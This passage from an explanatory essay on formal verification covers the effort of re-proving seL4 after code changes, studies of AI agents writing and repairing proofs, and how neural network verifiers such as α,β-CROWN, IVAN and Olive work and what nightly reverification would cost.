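| A deterministic specification | Mainly the abstract specification | About 18.5 person-months, including the change itself |

The size of a code change is a poor guide to how much proof work it requires, as the addition of reply capabilities to the kernel shows. A capability is a token that gives a program access to something the kernel manages. The kernel would create a reply capability whenever a program received a certain kind of message, and delete it after a single use. Creating and deleting capabilities safely depends on many preconditions, which the team now had to prove in many new places. Some did not hold there, so the team had to write special-case proofs or change existing invariants and prove those again for the whole kernel. The change affected less than 5% of the code, but the proof work took 17% as much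 effort as the original proof.

Klein and colleagues made the specification deterministic mainly to prove a new property, that the kernel keeps one program's data secret from another. They had to remove choices that the abstract specification had left open and then repair the earlier correctness proofs. This work took almost half of the 40.7 person-months they spent on the whole project. They still considered it worthwhile, because they estimated that proving secrecy directly about the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

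The seL4 project has updated its proofs continually since 2009, and its website calls predicting how much effort re-proof will take "a bit of a black art". Verification does save developers some work, because they no longer have to fix implementation bugs in the verified code. But a person-year of proof for a small feature would be hard to fit into production at Scania, where something in the vehicles changed every week.

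### Can AI do the repairs?

Those costs are for human labour, and by 2026 language models could do much of it. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested this on Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs that do several things at once, where proving a single lemma can take an expert hours or even days. They deleted the proofs from its four core modules, kept the statements, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write new proofs. Rocq checked each attempt and returned its error messages, and the model could retry each lemma up to 30 times.

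The system proved all 4,257 lemmas, 79% of them on the first attempt. The run took about 380 hours of model time, an average of 321 seconds per lemma, and needed no human help once started. The longest proof took 4.7 hours. The system also proved all 217 lemmas in a verification of parts of Rust's standard library. It probably didn't rely on memory of the published proofs, since the new proofs differed from the originals except in trivial cases. It also proved 72 lemmas in Lean that had no earlier Lean proofs.

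Smaller models have improved as well. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, small enough for a company to run on its own machines. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from seL4. The best earlier result on seL4 was 27.06%, on a different selection of theorems.

If a machine can rewrite every proof in a large library in 16 days, a team might be able to discard its old proofs after each change and generate new ones instead of repairing them, much as a network verifier computes a new proof after retraining. But in the Iris experiment, people had already written the 4,257 statements, which broke the problem into manageable steps, and all of them were true. After a change like seL4's reply capabilities, some of the old statements are false and some of the necessary ones haven't been written yet.

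Agents do worse when they must restore many annotations in a short time. In *VerusWeave*, Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) removed proof annotations from concurrent Verus programs and asked agents to restore them within 20 minutes, without changing the code or the specifications. Four agent systems running GPT-5.6 Luna completed 75% to 85% of the tasks with a selected gap, but only 29% to 47% of those that required restoring the selected proofs throughout a module. Stronger models were available by the time the paper appeared, so these figures probably understate what agents could do by the end of 2026.

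Proofs written by AI may break less often than those written by people, but they are not necessarily easier to repair. When Mandiga and Li compared the two on the same rewritten programs, unedited proofs from three specialised models had survival rates 16 to 20 percentage points higher than hand-written ones. That comparison covered at most 25 short programs, and nobody had designed the hand-written proofs to withstand changes. Among the proofs that broke, changing a single identifier fixed 58 of 85 AI-written ones, compared with 51 of 54 hand-written ones. Mandiga and Li did not measure how much work it would take to repair the rest.

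CertiGC is closer to real maintenance, because the code had changed and an important invariant had become false. Human developers had worked on the new version on and off since November 2024. In April 2026 Wang brought in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to repair the remaining proofs. The work took 12 days, with 59.3 hours of agent activity and 415 human prompts, or about seven per active hour. Codex also proposed the new invariant and wrote its first formal definition.

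Wang still had to judge whether that invariant was the right one and guard against extra preconditions, which would have made the proof easier but weakened the theorem. The project had no comparison group, so nobody can say how much time the agent saved. The project does show that an agent can help with a cross-cutting change under close supervision.

Faster proof writing would not by itself make this supervision unnecessary. A mathematical conjecture stays the same however long its proof takes, but engineers who maintain a verified program often have to prove a statement that somebody has just changed, perhaps wrongly, using assumptions about other software that may also have changed.

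### Deciding what to prove

Ma and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to resolve 500 real problem reports from Python projects. It resolved 85.0% without a formal specification and 95.1% when given a correct one. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one.

Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Most of the faulty ones constrained only part of the required behaviour. A program can satisfy such a specification and still contain the bug, like the absolute-value method in the first section.

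AI has therefore lowered three of the barriers that practitioners described: writing annotations, repairing proofs, and finding people with the expertise to do either. An agent could presumably also rewrite a proof that fails because of instability, although none of these studies measured that separately. People still do most of the work of deciding what to specify and checking that a specification means what they intended.

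Writing and reviewing specifications is much less work than proof writing was. Wang notes that the statements and definitions a person has to review are far shorter than the proofs. In seL4, the abstract specification was about 4,900 lines long and took roughly four person-months to write, compared with 20 person-years for the proof. But during the first stage of the proof, the team made some 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to a more detailed one. About half of these changes dealt with bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier.

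## How is a network verified, and what does one run cost?

After retraining, a network verifier computes a new proof automatically, so a rerun takes machine time, but nobody has to write a proof. The time depends mainly on how well branch and bound works on the new network.

### One run, step by step

The two-unit network from the first section, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), can illustrate the whole method with a slightly wider input range. Let x range from −1 to 2, and let the claim be that f(x) ≤ 1.2, which is true because f never exceeds 1.

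The verifier first propagates bounds through the layers. The first unit receives x, which lies in [−1, 2], and the second receives x − 1, which lies in [−2, 1], so both units are undecided. Plain intervals give f ≤ 2. Modern verifiers get tighter results by enclosing each undecided unit between straight lines. The line (2/3)(x + 1) joins the two ends of the first unit's graph and never falls below it. For the second unit, the line α(x − 1) never rises above the graph, for any slope α between 0 and 1. Taking α = 2/3 gives

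f(x) ≤ (2/3)(x + 1) − (2/3)(x − 1) = 4/3.

The x cancels, as it did in the first section's proof. In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes such lines layer by layer until the bound on the output depends only on the network's inputs. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 and 2026 competitions, adjusts these slopes by numerical optimisation to tighten the bound. The α in its name refers to the slopes.

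Next, the verifier compares the bound with the claim. Since 4/3 is more than 1.2, it hasn't proved the claim yet. The straight lines allow an output of 4/3 at x = 1, so that input might be a real counterexample, which would end the run. But the real network gives f(1) = 1, which satisfies the claim. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, call such a point a spurious counterexample because it violates the claim only in the approximation.

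The verifier now picks an undecided ReLU, here the first unit, which switches at x = 0. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit inactive and one with it active, and bounds each case separately.

| Case | First unit | Second unit | Upper bound on f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | undecided | undecided | 4/3 | split |
| −1 ≤ x < 0 | inactive | inactive | 0 | proved |
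| 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 | active | undecided | 1 | proved |

In the last case the second unit is still undecided, but the slope α = 1 gives f(x) ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1, so the verifier doesn't need to split it. The proof is complete after one split and three rounds of bounding. In a harder problem the verifier would keep splitting the unproved cases until it had proved them all, found a real counterexample or run out of time.

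Ugare and colleagues work through a slightly larger network, with two inputs and four ReLUs. They want to prove that a quantity is non-negative, but its initial lower bound is −7. After four splits and nine rounds of bounding, the verifier has proved all five remaining cases.

A verifier can also split an input range, for example at its midpoint. This works well for a controller with five inputs. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving every range once would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces. For image networks, verifiers therefore usually split ReLUs instead. The verifier uses a scoring rule, which a person can choose or tune, to select the next ReLU to split.

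### Why the worst case is so bad, and why most cases are better

Every split can double the number of cases, so n undecided units may require as many as 2ⁿ cases. If all 300 units in an ACAS Xu network were undecided, the maximum would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this problem entirely, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved in the *Reluplex* paper. A counterexample is easy to check, but a method that always found one quickly could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

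Turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network shows the difficulty. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a whole list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". Each variable becomes a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) outputs 1 if that clause is false and 0 if it is true. Subtracting all the clause units from 1 gives an output that reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

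The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs a second output to rule those out. This output is the sum, over all variables a, of ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether such an input exists could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

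Some puzzles are hard, but many are easy. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark of 100 random puzzles encoded in this way, with up to 100 variables each. Four verifiers solved all of them within the limit of about 100 seconds per puzzle.

Verifiers of ordinary networks usually avoid the worst case too. When the input region is small, the first bounds often determine whether most units are active. Only the remaining units might need splitting, and many of them may not, like the second unit in the example. Good bounds can also prove a case early, so it needs no further splitting.

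The 2026 competition included a basic verifier, SuperSimple, that never splits. It searches for a counterexample, computes bounds with optimised slopes, and stops without a result if the bounds are too loose. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for the winner. The share of problems that need no splitting is probably higher in everyday use than in the competition, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed problems that simple bounds could prove.

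### What the competition shows

The competition, VNN-COMP, runs every entrant's verifier on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A benchmark is a set of related problems, called instances, whose time limits should add up to no more than six hours. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores nothing.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances in the main part of the competition. The tables for its 16 benchmarks add up to 2,699 instances. The 2026 competition was larger because its main part added seven of the nine secondary benchmarks from 2025, or new versions of them, and one entirely new benchmark.

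| α,β-CROWN, main benchmarks | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 16 | 24 |
| Instances | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| Properties proved | 1,493 | 1,982 |
| Counterexamples found | 1,082 | 1,182 |
| Unsolved | 124 (4.6%) | 209 (6.2%) |

More than a third of the 2026 answers were counterexamples, so a "solved" instance is not necessarily a safe one. The solved totals are also high largely because of one benchmark of 1,080 instances on tiny sentence classifiers, with about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases) each. Without it, the unsolved share rises to 7.7% in 2025 and 9.1% in 2026. A benchmark enters the main part only if at least half of the entrants vote for it, which probably favours networks that their tools can handle.

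All 124 unsolved instances in 2025 involved image classifiers, and 71 of them came from the 200-instance CIFAR-100 benchmark. In 2026, α,β-CROWN left 40 instances of that benchmark unsolved, but the two years didn't use identical instances, so the comparison is only a rough sign of progress. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 instances in total, and its developers built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. Building a competitive verifier may therefore no longer take years of specialist programming.

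Small controllers are now fast to verify. The original ACAS Xu runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 α,β-CROWN solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances, each within the 116-second limit. The first few dozen proofs in the published results took about 1.5 to 2.5 seconds each, and the counterexamples took less than half a second.

### Which properties, and how large a network?

Most of the benchmarks concern local robustness around chosen inputs, and the regions can be very small. In one benchmark, each colour value in an image may change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. In another, which tests a classifier for indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

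Controllers and other networks with few inputs allow broader claims. One benchmark contains safety certificates for nine control tasks, each with two to six state variables. A safety certificate here is a network meant to identify states from which the system can stay safe. The property must hold over the whole bounded state space, and α,β-CROWN solved all 12 instances. Other benchmarks test whether a network predicts an item's location in a database closely enough, or whether a network's output settings for a power grid stay within the grid's limits.

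Most specifications cover a single pass through a network. To prove that an aircraft stays safe throughout a flight, an engineer also needs a model of how the aircraft responds to each command. The control benchmark includes such models in the networks, but the systems it models are simple.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, much as the number of changed lines was for seL4. The networks in the 2026 competition range from about 100 parameters to the 138 million of VGG-16, an image classifier. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of VGG-16's properties, some of which allow only one pixel to change. It did much worse on two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, leaving 77 of 200 instances unsolved. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. A lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported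 proofs for all 200 instances, but the benchmark may not expose wrong answers, according to its designers.

Today's large models are far beyond this range. A language model with 100 billion parameters is about 700 times the size of VGG-16 and over a million times the size of those two transformers, which have only two or three layers. The sentence-classifier benchmark avoids the problem by verifying only a small classifier, which reads the 30 numbers that a language model produces from each sentence. The proof doesn't cover a rephrased sentence whose numbers fall outside the verified region.

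### What would a nightly rerun cost?

Suppose a team retrains a network every day and verifies it every night. The competition's figures allow a rough estimate of what this would take for a small controller and for an image classifier that is large by the field's standards.

The controller is ACAS Xu, which has 186 queries on 45 networks. Each query is assumed to take 2 seconds, in line with the published times, plus the 5.6 seconds that Ladner and colleagues measured for starting α,β-CROWN, so starting the tool takes longer than the proof.

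The classifier comes from a new benchmark in the 2026 competition. The benchmark's designer trained six image networks with a method meant to make them easier to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness properties for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. For the most difficult network, 1,433 properties timed out. Ladner and colleagues don't give the average time for the other 8,567, so I assume 10 seconds each, including start-up.

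The estimate also assumes that a retrained network is about as hard to verify as the old one, that the classifier runs used a machine as fast as the competition's, and that such a machine (32 virtual processors and one graphics card) rents for $2.50 an hour.

| | Small controller | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts | none | 1,433 × 1,000 s = 1,433,000 s |
| Other queries | 186 × 7.6 s ≈ 1,414 s | 8,567 × 10 s = 85,670 s |
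| Machine time per night | about 24 minutes | about 422 hours |
| Cost per night | about $1 | about $1,055 |
| Cost per year | about $360 | about $385,000 |

Verifying the classifier costs roughly a thousand times as much as verifying the controller, and finishing in eight hours would take about 53 machines. If an engineer costs an employer $200,000 a year, the annual verification bill would pay for nearly two engineers. Machine time can therefore be as serious an expense as proof-writing, although a team can buy more of it at short notice.

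The most uncertain figure, the 10 seconds for each query that finishes, has little effect on the total. At 50 seconds each, the total would rise only to about 517 hours, because timeouts account for most of it. For the controller, the night's work would take six hours and cost $15 even if every query ran to its 116-second limit.

A team could save money by checking fewer images. A random sample of 200 would take about 8.4 hours and cost $21, but the guarantee would cover only the regions around those images. A shorter time limit would also save money but leave more properties undecided. A longer limit might settle some of the 1,433 undecided properties, but no one can predict how many, because each further level of splits can double the work.

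These estimates assume that the verifier starts from scratch every night. Ugare and colleagues identify this as a basic limitation of earlier complete verifiers, which repeated the whole search even when the weights had barely changed.

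## Can the old proof be reused after retraining?

Ugare and colleagues built IVAN, a tool that records how branch and bound split the problem for the old network and starts the new proof from that record. A small change to the weights usually leaves a network's behaviour much the same, so the splits that helped before are likely to help again.

### Starting from the old case splits

IVAN stores the splits as a tree, with the whole problem at the root, two branches for each split, and the proved cases at the leaves. For the two-unit network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and the claim f(x) ≤ 1.5, the tree has one split, on the second unit.

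Suppose retraining changes the second unit's bias from −1 to −1.2, so the unit now switches at x = 1.2. The stored split still applies because it refers to the unit, not the point where it switches. With the second unit inactive, f(x) = x, which is at most 1.2. With both units active, f(x) = x − (x − 1.2) = 1.2. The verifier proves the claim by bounding these two cases, without first trying the whole problem or choosing a split.

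Reusing an outdated tree can waste time, but it can't make the verifier accept a false claim. Each unit is either active or inactive on any given input, so the cases at the leaves cover all inputs whatever the weights are, and the verifier bounds every case again with the new weights. If it can't prove a case, it splits that case further. No person has to intervene, whereas someone had to when the counting loop's invariant no longer fit the code.

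Some of the old splits will have been poor choices. IVAN measures how much each split improved the bound in whichever of its two halves improved less. If the improvement was too small, IVAN removes the split and keeps the branches under only one half. When choosing further splits, it also gives higher scores to units that were useful in the old proof. In the four-ReLU example from the previous section, a fresh run on a slightly altered network again takes nine rounds of bounding. Starting from the old tree takes five, and removing one poor split first reduces this to three.

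### How much time does this save?

Ugare and colleagues found that IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as a fresh run on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu. The largest speedup was 43 times, on a property whose verification time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Removing poor splits had cut that property's tree from 345 nodes to 28. Easy properties gained little or nothing, but this hardly matters because they take so little time to verify.

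These main tests used quantised networks, whose weights had only been rounded, not retrained. Even so, coarser rounding reduced the benefit. On ACAS Xu, the speedup was 9.5 times with 16-bit numbers and 3.1 times with 8-bit numbers.

As a stress test, Ugare and colleagues also randomly changed every weight by 2%, 5% or 10% and verified 100 properties of each altered network. The table gives IVAN's speed relative to a fresh run, so a figure below 1 means reuse made verification slower.

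| Network | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 512 units | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digit classifier, 9,508 units | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photo classifier, 4,852 units | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photo classifier, 6,244 units | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photo classifier, 6,756 units | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

With a 10% change, reusing the old tree was slower than a fresh run on four of the five networks, and on one of them it took about 1.75 times as long. The tree no longer suited the changed network, so the verifier had to process unhelpful splits.

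According to Ugare and colleagues, even the 2% change is larger overall than what fine-tuning usually causes. This is encouraging only if random changes affect a network about as much as training changes of the same size, which is doubtful. Suppose a unit adds up 100 inputs that each contribute 0.1. If every weight moves randomly up or down by 2%, most of the changes cancel out and the sum typically moves by about 0.02. If training moves every weight by 2% in the same direction, the sum moves by 0.2. Training can therefore alter a network's behaviour as much as a random change several times larger.

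*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a tool that also starts from the old tree. Olive first checks the cases most likely to contain a counterexample, which are those deep in the tree and those with the worst bounds in the old proof. It speeds up verification most when the claim is false, because one counterexample ends the run. When the claim is true, Olive must prove every case and takes about as long as IVAN.

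The tests covered 1,445 problems on 15 altered networks. Depending on the network, IVAN was 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as a basic branch-and-bound verifier starting from scratch, and Olive was 1.7 to 36 times as fast. Olive also beat α,β-CROWN, the competition winner, on 14 of the 15 networks. But none of these networks had been retrained either. Zhang and colleagues quantised some and set some of the weights to zero in the others. They also chose problems with fairly large old trees, so each had something worth reusing.

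Reuse can also fail abruptly. On two photo classifiers, both tools stayed faster than a fresh run when up to 3% of the weights were set to zero. At 7% they took about 8 times as long as a fresh run on one network and 14 times on the other. At 12% they took more than 30 times as long on both. Yet on the smaller digit classifiers, reuse still helped at 12%. So there is no single percentage at which a team should discard the old tree, and Zhang and colleagues leave that judgement to practitioners. A cautious team could start both kinds of run at once and stop when either finishes, which would at most double the machine time of a fresh run.

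### How far can the weights move?

For changes to the last layer only, Ugare and colleagues prove that the old tree gives the same verdict as before if the change is small enough:

δ ≤ |LB| / (‖C‖ · η).

Here δ is the size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. To define LB and C, one first rewrites the claim so that some expression must not be negative. For the two-unit network, that expression is 1.5 − f(x). LB is the lower bound on the expression that the verifier obtained with the old tree, and C lists the coefficients of the network's outputs in the expression. The only output here is f(x), with coefficient −1, so ‖C‖ = 1. η is the greatest length of the vector of values that enter the last layer.

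The formula compares the margin in the old proof with the largest possible change in the output. Changing the last layer's weights changes the output by the sum of each weight change times the value that weight multiplies. That sum can't exceed δ · η, so the old proof still holds if δ · η is no more than the margin.

In the two-unit network, the old split proves that f(x) is at most 1, which gives LB = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The values entering the last layer are ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1). They are largest at x = 2, where they equal 2 and 1, so η = √(2² + 1²) = √5 ≈ 2.24. The limit on δ is therefore 0.5 / 2.24, or about 0.22. The table shows what happens when retraining changes the output weights from their original values of 1 and −1.

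| New output weights | Size of change δ | Within the limit? | Largest f(x) | Is f(x) ≤ 1.5 true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and −0.9 | 0.14 | yes | 1.3 | yes |
| 1.2 and −0.9 | 0.22 | exactly at it | 1.5 | yes, with no margin |
| 1.3 and −0.7 | 0.42 | no | 1.9 | no |
| 0.7 and −1.3 | 0.42 | no | 0.7 | yes |

With weights 1.1 and −0.9, the output when both units are active is 1.1x − 0.9(x − 1) = 0.2x + 0.9. It reaches 1.3 at x = 2, so the old split still proves the claim. The second row shows that the limit can't be any looser for this network, because a slightly larger change in the same direction would make the claim false. The last row shows that the claim may still hold after a change beyond the limit, but the formula no longer guarantees it, so the verifier has to bound the cases again to check.

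With weights 1.3 and −0.7, f(2) = 2.6 − 0.7 = 1.9, so the claim is false, and no better split or longer time limit can make it provable. When the programmer reversed the counting loop, the program was still correct and only the proof needed repair. After retraining, however, a proof may fail because the network no longer has the property.

A complete verifier with enough time can tell the two situations apart by finding a counterexample such as x = 2. The team then has to reject the new weights, train the network further, or decide that the specification was too strict, as happened with one of the ACAS Xu properties. A programmer who rewrites a verified function knows its contract and tries to meet it, but ordinary training only improves the network's results on the training examples, so it can break a property that nobody included in the training objective. The alternative is to keep the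 weights inside a set already proved safe.

### Reusing bounds instead of splits

An old proof also contains bounds on the values in each layer. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) proposed storing these bounds to help verify fine-tuned networks for automated driving. Suppose the old proof showed that the permitted inputs lead to first-layer values in a set S₁, that values in S₁ lead to second-layer values in S₂, and so on until the outputs, which are all safe. The verifier checks whether each layer of the new network still takes every value in one stored set into the next. If every layer passes, the safety property holds for the new network.

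The stored sets work like contracts in Dafny. The set before each layer is its precondition, and the set after it is its postcondition, so the verifier can check the layers separately and in parallel. Checking one layer is much easier than verifying the whole network.

The method needs some slack in the stored sets. In the two-unit network, suppose the stored fact about the hidden layer is that the first unit's value exceeds the second's by at most 1.3. This is enough to prove f(x) ≤ 1.5, and the old network satisfies it easily, since its difference never exceeds 1. If retraining changes the second unit's bias to −1.2, the difference is at most 1.2 and the old proof still holds. If the bias becomes −1.4, the difference reaches 1.4 and the check fails, although f(x) ≤ 1.5 is still true. A failed check doesn't show that the property no longer holds, as a counterexample would. Cheng and Yan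 suggest checking several layers together in such cases, which is more precise but takes more work.

Their approach also handles a wider precondition, which a team may need when it retrains a network because unfamiliar inputs appeared on the road. In one example, a slightly wider input range raises the quickly computed bound on a unit from 12 to 12.4, just above the stored limit. An exact calculation over the first two layers shows the unit's value never exceeds 6.2, so the rest of the old proof still applies.

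Cheng and Yan tried the approach on a one-tenth-scale car that follows lanes by camera. Their method covers both wider input ranges and changed weights, and in the best case the new proof took 0.16% as long as the original. They assume that fine-tuning uses a very small learning rate, such as 0.001, so that each training step changes the weights only slightly.

Some networks keep learning while they are in use, such as one that predicts a vehicle's path and adapts to its driver, so verification has to keep up with the changes. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, combine several kinds of reuse. They keep the old splits, calculate how much change the proof can tolerate, and reuse the bounds of layers that haven't changed. They report speedups of up to 100 times, but their tests cover changes to the inputs as well as to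 the weights. They also use "fine-tuning" to mean changing only the last layer, which leaves the bounds on all earlier layers valid.

### Code edits are local, but weight updates spread

Incremental verification is well established for ordinary programs, and some of it works at industrial scale. It relies on most edits affecting a small part of the code. Ugare and colleagues point out that updates to a network usually change weights in many layers, which makes the old proof harder to reuse.

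Retraining usually changes most of the weights at once, because it calculates how each one contributed to the error and adjusts them all accordingly. In an ACAS Xu network, every unit in the first layer feeds all 50 units in the second, and each of those feeds all 50 in the third. Changing even one weight in the first layer can therefore alter the values of all 250 units in the later layers, and the old bounds on those units may no longer be correct.

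The contrast has exceptions. Adding reply capabilities to seL4, for example, changed little code but affected invariants throughout the kernel. Retraining keeps the arrangement of the units, so the old tree of splits still applies, though it wouldn't if the team added a layer. A team can also make retraining local by freezing every layer except the last, but this limits what the network can learn.

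### Reuse when the weights don't change

Reuse has limits even when the network stays the same. Verifying one image can involve thousands of similar queries, such as one for each place a small patch might cover. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, noticed that the bounds for one query often lie inside those for another at a middle layer. They store a set of values at that layer, called a template, for which they have already proved that the network's answer is correct. If the bounds for a later query fall inside the template, the verifier can stop there. In their experiments, up to 95% of queries matched a template.

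Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied when proof sharing saves time in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. The saving is roughly the share of queries that match a template, multiplied by the share of layers they skip. Suppose a network has seven layers and the template is at the second, so a match skips five-sevenths of the work. If 60% of queries match, the verifier saves about 43% of the original time. If creating and checking templates adds back 10%, the run takes 67% of the original time. But if only 5% of queries match, the saving is less than 4%, which is smaller than the 10% overhead, so the run is slower than it would be without templates.

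Match rates varied greatly but were generally higher for networks from certified training, which optimises provable bounds on the output, than for networks from ordinary training. Where few queries matched, the earlier method slowed verification by up to 14%. Das and colleagues built a tool that tries the templates on 200 sample queries per image and turns them off if they are unlikely to help. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the earlier method. Compared with using no templates, it was at best 2.10 times as fast and occasionally a few per cent slower. A similar trial on a sample of properties might show whether an old proof is worth reusing after retraining, though the study covered only fixed networks.

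Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues reuse a different part of the proof in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). When their verifier finds that no counterexample can exist with a certain combination of active and inactive units, it stores the combination as a conflict. It can then skip that combination in later queries with a narrower precondition. This made the verifier 1.35 times as fast at finding the largest region in which an image classifier's answer stays the same.

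Conflicts are riskier to carry over to new weights than splits are, because a conflict is a claim about the weights, while a split is only a suggestion about which cases to examine. In the original two-unit network, the second unit can't be active while the first is inactive, because the second needs x > 1 and the first is active whenever x > 0. If retraining changes the second unit's bias to 0.5, that unit is active whenever x > −0.5, so the combination occurs for every x between −0.5 and 0. A verifier that relied on the old conflict would skip those inputs. Elsaleh and colleagues therefore allow reuse only between queries about the same network.

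Their other speedup, of 1.92 times, comes from a project that did involve retraining. A program trained a safety certificate for spacecraft docking, verified it, and trained it again on any counterexamples. But the verifier passed conflicts only from a query to the smaller pieces it split that query into, and carried nothing over from one version of the certificate to the next.

### What would reuse save on a nightly run?

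Reusing the old proof would save little time for a small controller. Starting the tool takes most of the 24 minutes estimated for ACAS Xu in the previous section, so making the proofs 3.8 times as fast would save less than five minutes.

For the large image classifier, 398 of the estimated 422 machine hours per night went on queries that timed out. If reuse made the other queries 2.4 times as fast but solved none of those that timed out, it would save about 14 hours, or 3% of the total. The benefit therefore depends mainly on how many of the timed-out queries reuse can solve. In the tests on quantised image classifiers by Ugare and colleagues, IVAN solved at most four problems per altered network that a fresh run could not. In those by Zhang and colleagues, IVAN solved up to 17 such problems and Olive up to 23.

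It is also unclear whether any of these speedups would persist after ordinary retraining. Cheng and Yan's small-car experiment comes closest to testing this, because they set out to verify fine-tuned networks, but they assume that the weights barely change. Apparently nobody has published a test that verifies a network, retrains all its layers on new data until its behaviour noticeably changes, and then compares reusing the old proof with starting from scratch. IVAN's code is public, so a team that already retrains and verifies a ReLU network could run this comparison.

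## Can engineers steer and trust a network verifier?

Queries that timed out took up most of the machine time in the nightly estimate, and after each one an engineer has to decide what to try next, as a Dafny user does when the solver gives up. For a network, the main options are these:

| What the engineer changes | Effect on the guarantee | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The time limit or the rule for choosing splits | None | The benefit is hard to predict |
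| The input region, by dividing it into separate queries | None | The number of queries grows quickly |
| The property, for example by allowing smaller changes to an image | Weaker | The proof covers fewer inputs |
| The architecture | Applies to a different network | The team must train again and may lose accuracy |
| The training method | Applies to a different network | The same |

Dividing the region is practical for a controller with a few inputs, but not for an image with thousands of pixels.

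A Dafny user can also add a lemma or an assertion. The developer whose proof about prices failed could assert the sign of a product because they knew what the numbers meant. In principle, an engineer could similarly propose a bound on a network's hidden unit, which a verifier could check and then use. But training gives hidden units no documented meaning, so the engineer can only find out which bounds are true and useful by having a program compute them.

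The control engineers still have is mostly over settings. The developers of two 2025 competition entrants, PyRAT and NNV, choose different methods for different benchmarks. Tuning isn't essential, though, since NeuralSAT came second that year without it, solving 2,437 instances to the winner's 2,575. Kaulen and colleagues include less tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

Network verifiers also have a counterpart to proof instability. Li and Nguyen contributed a benchmark made with their tool Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. It does this by turning units that are always active or always inactive into undecided ones. The two-unit network shows how this can happen. For x between 0 and 2, the first unit is always active and outputs x. One could replace it with

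ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x) + 0.5,

which also equals x. But both new units are undecided, so the network now has three undecided units instead of one, and up to eight cases instead of two. Ordinary retraining wouldn't make this exact change, but it can move units into the undecided range while barely affecting the network's answers.

### One team's attempt

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues describe trying to verify a network for a small robot car. The car uses a camera to follow a track of Lego road plates, and the network estimates where the centre of the track lies in each picture. The team trained the network on 385 pictures. To make verification feasible, they halved the pictures' width and height to 112 pixels and removed the colour, which left a network of 234,136 parameters. They wanted to prove that slightly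 changing the pixels in a given picture would move the estimated point by no more than a set distance.

They found that α,β-CROWN could not handle a network that outputs coordinates rather than a class unless they modified the tool. They then tried DNNV, a common interface to several verifiers. It required old versions of Python and other packages, and they managed to install only four of its verifiers. Two rejected the network because it contained unsupported operations, one stopped with a generic error, and one returned "unknown" after five seconds.

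A third tool, NNV, accepted the network and computed bounds. When each pixel could change by 0.001 on the normalised scale, the bounds put the track's centre anywhere from 9 to 107 horizontally, in a picture 112 pixels wide. At 0.01 they covered the whole picture. Bukhari and colleagues had also trained a second network with the property as part of its training objective. In tests it satisfied the property far more often, but its bounds were no tighter. They take the wide bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes. The cause could also be a loose approximation in NNV, and an engineer would need to know the tool well to tell which.

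The team also often had to convert its data and network to other formats, but it doesn't say how many hours this took. Many tools supported neither the network's max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch of an image, nor tanh, the smooth function at the network's end. The team concludes that the architecture can make verification difficult or impossible.

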